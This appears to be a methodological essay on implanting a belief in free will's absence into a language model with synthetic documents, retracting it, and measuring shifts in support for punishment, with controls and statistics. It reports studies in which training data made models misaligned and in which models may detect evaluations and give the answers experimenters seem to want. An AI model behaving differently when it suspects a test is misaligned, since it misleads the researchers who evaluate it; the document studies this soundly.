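Training on false facts can make a model worse at telling what is true in general. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models about 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. The score was the average probability a model gave to the real things being real, minus the same average for the fictional things, so a perfect score is 1. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost their ability to tell real things from invented ones, but a model trained on many facts, each stated in a tag before its document, kept most of that ability.

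All of these models scored about as well as the original on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, so an experimenter who relies on such tests to rule out damage could miss this kind of damage.

If training makes a model less certain of everything, the damage could easily be mistaken for mediation. The model may deny free will less often and also give more mixed answers about punishment, which would move both scores back towards the middle. Implanting and retraction both use thousands of machine-written documents, so the damage may build up. The researcher should repeat the test of real and fictional things at every stage, for every copy of the model.

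It's unclear whether documents about free will do this kind of harm, since they aren't known to be false. A good control is to implant and retract a second belief that is equally contested but has no bearing on what anyone deserves, such as the belief that numbers exist independently of human minds. If retracting that belief also brings back support for retribution, the cause is something retractions have in common.

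A lower learning rate may limit the side effects. Sutradhar and Roger compared three rates, and within 64 steps all of them made the model believe facts placed in the tag to the same degree. Only the lowest rate did this without also making the model believe the facts when the tag was absent. The equivalent for a retraction is to use the lowest rate that still removes the belief.

### The order of training

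Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, erased facts from three small models, one at a time, by editing their weights directly. Erasing the Eiffel Tower's location and then the Louvre's gave a different model from erasing them in the reverse order, and the difference was 81% to 100% of the size of the whole edit. For two unrelated facts, about the Eiffel Tower and the creator of Python, the difference was 47% to 68%.

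The order also affected a fact that Schessl hadn't targeted. In one model, the error on the Colosseum's location was 0.85 with one order and 6.50 with the other, where a higher error means the model assigns the right answer a lower probability. Erased facts also partly came back. In another model, erasing the Eiffel Tower's location raised the error from 0.05 to 8.91, but the error fell to 5.21 and then 4.85 as Schessl erased two other facts.

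These results come from small models, a single set of six facts, and edits rather than fine-tuning, so the figures may not carry over. But changing the order of edits did the most harm when topics were connected, and determinism and retribution are closely connected. The experimenter should therefore start every comparison from a saved copy of the same implanted model, and never retract one belief and then another in the same copy. If each model has to hold both determinism and the belief about numbers, she can implant determinism first in half the runs and second in the other half. She also needs to retest the belief after any later training, because a retraction that passed its checks may not last.

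### Documents and chat examples

The format of the retraction affects which kind of error is more likely. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated features linked to emergent misalignment. Many were about villains and domination. Training on these pages, even after cleaning and recasting them, did not reliably make models misaligned. The highest misalignment rate for Gemma 3 27B was 4.58%, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent.

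The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time and remained mostly coherent. Questions and answers inspired by randomly chosen pages raised the rate to only 3.96%, so the content mattered, but it had little effect until a model rewrote it as an exchange with an assistant. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the exchange format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference.

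*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* also found that chat examples instilled traits robustly in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, including in situations unlike the training data.

A retraction made of chat examples is therefore more likely to change the model's character along with its belief, making the moral shift seem to depend on the belief when it doesn't. If the retraction is made of documents, it may leave the model's conversation largely unchanged, so that the shift seems independent of the belief even when it isn't. The experimenter can run both versions. If they remove the belief equally well, including on indirect questions, but only the chat version restores support for retribution, she has reason to suspect a change of character. The neutral texts must also come in both formats.

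### A model that recognises the correction

The purpose of the experiment is fairly obvious when a model is trained on thousands of documents insisting that people can act otherwise and then asked about murderers. A capable model might infer that purpose and give the answers the experimenter seems to want, as human participants sometimes do. These answers would usually make the moral shift appear to depend on the belief, but a model that treats the questions as a consistency test might keep its earlier verdicts instead.

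OpenAI acknowledges that its documents may have made models more aware of being evaluated rather than better aligned, and leaves controlling for this to future work. Similarly, Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believes tagged facts about its own situation, because it may just be going along with the prompt.

Retracting the belief about numbers only partly controls for compliance because, although it looks just as much like a correction, it doesn't suggest any particular answer about punishment. A better control is to hide the moral questions in ordinary tasks, for example by asking the model to draft a letter to a parole board and noting which reasons it gives. The experimenter can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests and compare how often they appear in each copy. To estimate how far compliance alone could move the answers, she can adapt the warning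 prompt that Slocum and colleagues used and tell a copy of the implanted model that researchers believe it holds a false view of free will. If this raises support for retribution by several points without changing the belief, some of the recovery after retraction may also be compliance.

### The control arms

Each version of the experiment is called an arm, as in a medical trial. The table lists the minimum set of arms, with invented results. "Implanted" means a model trained to believe both determinism and the claim about numbers. The persona arm uses the lenient copy from the previous section, which was never trained on texts about determinism.

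| Arm | Starting model and third-stage texts | What it controls for | Denies free will | Endorses retribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted retraction | Implanted; texts on free choice | (the main result) | 85% → 10% | 40% → 57% |
| Neutral text | Implanted; gardening and bridges, equal length and amount | Further training, drift, style | 85% → 80% | 40% → 52% |
| Unrelated retraction | Implanted; texts denying that numbers exist | Effects of any correction | 85% → 81% | 40% → 52% |
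| Sham | Style-matched training, no determinism; texts on free choice | Moral content in the retraction | 5% → 4% | 60% → 60% |
| Known persona shift | Lenient; texts on free choice | Loss of the lenient character | 5% → 4% | 40% → 52% |

In these results, every lenient model regains 12 points, whichever documents it is trained on. The sham model's score doesn't change, so the retraction documents don't seem to promote retribution themselves. The extra 5 points return only when the model held the belief and then lost it.

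Other results would change the conclusion. If the persona arm rose to 56%, texts about free choice would remove a lenient character better than texts about gardening, and almost nothing would be left for the belief to explain. If the sham model rose to 63%, 3 of the 5 points might be direct persuasion, leaving the belief to explain 2 points out of 20, or 0.10.

### What the subtraction assumes

The calculation 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 is simple, but it depends on several assumptions.

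The control assumes that the neutral gardening text has the same side effects as the retraction documents. Matching the two sets in length and amount doesn't guarantee this, because one set may be harder for the model to predict and so change its weights more. The experimenter can check by doubling the amount of neutral text. If support for retribution then rises from 52% to 57%, the retraction may have differed from the neutral text only in strength. If it stays at 52%, the side effect has probably reached its limit.

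The subtraction also assumes that the two effects add up. Suppose many of the lenient answers needed both the belief and a gentler character, so that removing either one brings the old answer back. The gardening text then restores some answers that losing the belief would also have restored, and the subtraction underestimates the belief's effect. Neutral training also leaves only 8 of the lost points to recover. Removing the belief recovered 5 of those 8, or 0.63. The experimenter should report both this figure and 0.25, the belief's share of the original shift.

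A third assumption is that neutral training doesn't change how the model uses the belief. The gardening copy still denies free will in 80% of answers, but it may have stopped using determinism to answer questions about punishment. Part of the 0.60 would then be due to the belief. Indirect questions and the reasons the copy gives for its verdicts can both test this.

Finally, the subtraction treats one copy as having the belief and the other as lacking it. The two copies actually differ by 70 points (80% against 10%), while implanting changed the belief by 80. If the belief's effect is proportional to its strength, the corrected share is 0.25 × 80/70, or about 0.29. The adjustment is small here, but it would be large if the retraction had removed only half of the belief.

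### Implanting the belief again

The experimenter can strengthen the result by adding a fourth stage after the retraction, training the model to deny free will again and checking whether its support for retribution falls again. Behavioural researchers extend withdrawal designs in the same way, by reintroducing the treatment. A steady drift might coincide with one retraction, but it is unlikely to reverse direction when the belief returns.

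Reusing the original documents would also bring back whatever else they taught, so new documents in a plainer style are better. In the example, 5 of the 20 points seem to depend on the belief, so support for retribution should fall from 57% to about 52%. If it falls to 40%, the new documents have probably also produced a lenient character. If it stays at 57% although the model again denies free will in 85% of answers, the likely explanations are that the belief never mattered or that the retraction documents taught the model to argue, as compatibilists do, that people can deserve punishment even if they could not have done otherwise.

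A model also relearns a behaviour faster than it first learned it. Huang and colleagues trained models on one behaviour, reversed it, and then trained them on the original behaviour again. To make the comparison fair, they started the last stage from saved copies whose scores were closest to the original model's. The behaviour came back faster when the initial training had been longer, and models that had recovered from emergent misalignment became misaligned again after only a few steps.

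The experimenter should stop re-implanting determinism when denial of free will reaches 85%, rather than after a fixed number of documents. She should also test the model at short intervals during training, since an old character may return as quickly as an old belief. If leniency returns while the model still mostly affirms free will, the character is the likelier cause. Training a copy of the retracted model on neutral text for just as long shows how much the leniency score would have changed from further training alone. If determinism takes hold after a few hundred documents when it originally took thousands, the retraction left a trace of the original training, even if that trace wasn't affecting the model's answers.

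### Judging, seeds and predictions

Careless scoring can produce a difference of 5 points. The judge, usually another language model, should see the answers in random order, without knowing which arm or stage they come from. Sutradhar and Roger gave their judge descriptions of two worlds, one where the implanted fact holds and one where it doesn't, and asked it which world an answer fitted, without saying which description was true. For the punishment questions, one description can present the retributive view and the other its rejection. The experimenter should also remove remarks about determinism from the answers where possible, because they reveal the arm and might lead the judge to read leniency into an ambiguous verdict.

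Discarding unclear answers can distort the score. Slocum and colleagues discarded responses that their judge found ambiguous, which is reasonable when such responses are rare. Suppose the implanted model endorses retribution in 40 of 100 answers and rejects it in 60. After retraction, it still endorses it in 40, but 30 of the 60 rejections have become noncommittal. If the experimenter discards those 30, the score is 40 out of 70, or 57%, the same as for the successful retraction, although the model endorses retribution no more often than before. Sutradhar and Roger avoided this by dividing by the full number of questions in every arm. The experimenter should do the same and report noncommittal answers separately.

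Human reviewers should check a sample of the judge's verdicts. Vetter and colleagues cite a comparison in which a judge like theirs agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 93% of answers. That is good enough for most purposes, but a judge that is wrong about 9 answers in 100 could hide or create a 5-point difference between arms if its errors lean towards leniency in only one of them.

Repeating the training is just as important. With the run-to-run variation in the Greek experiment, detecting a 5-point difference between two arms takes 17 runs in each, or 85 for all five arms. The experimenter can probably use fewer if she starts the targeted and neutral arms from the same implanted copy and analyses the difference within each pair, since any quirk of that copy affects both. She still has to repeat the implanting with new seeds, because many retractions of a single model provide little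 evidence about other models. Huang and colleagues used three seeds, Vetter and colleagues used one throughout, and Schessl's procedure involved no randomness, so none of their results gives a good idea of how much a moral score would vary.

With this many arms, it is easy to find a comparison that supports a favourite explanation, so the experimenter should write down her predictions before training. Schessl wrote down four and stated in advance that the opposite result would support the theory under test. One prediction was that erasing a fact would do most harm to closely related facts, and Schessl reported that it failed in the smallest model.

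For the free-will experiment, the predictions should include the expected score in each arm under each explanation, the level at which a retraction counts as successful, the rules for excluding a damaged run, and the margin by which the targeted arm must beat the neutral one. If she had set that margin at 8 points, the invented experiment would not reach it, and she would have to report that it found no convincing dependence on the belief, despite a reversal fraction of 0.85.
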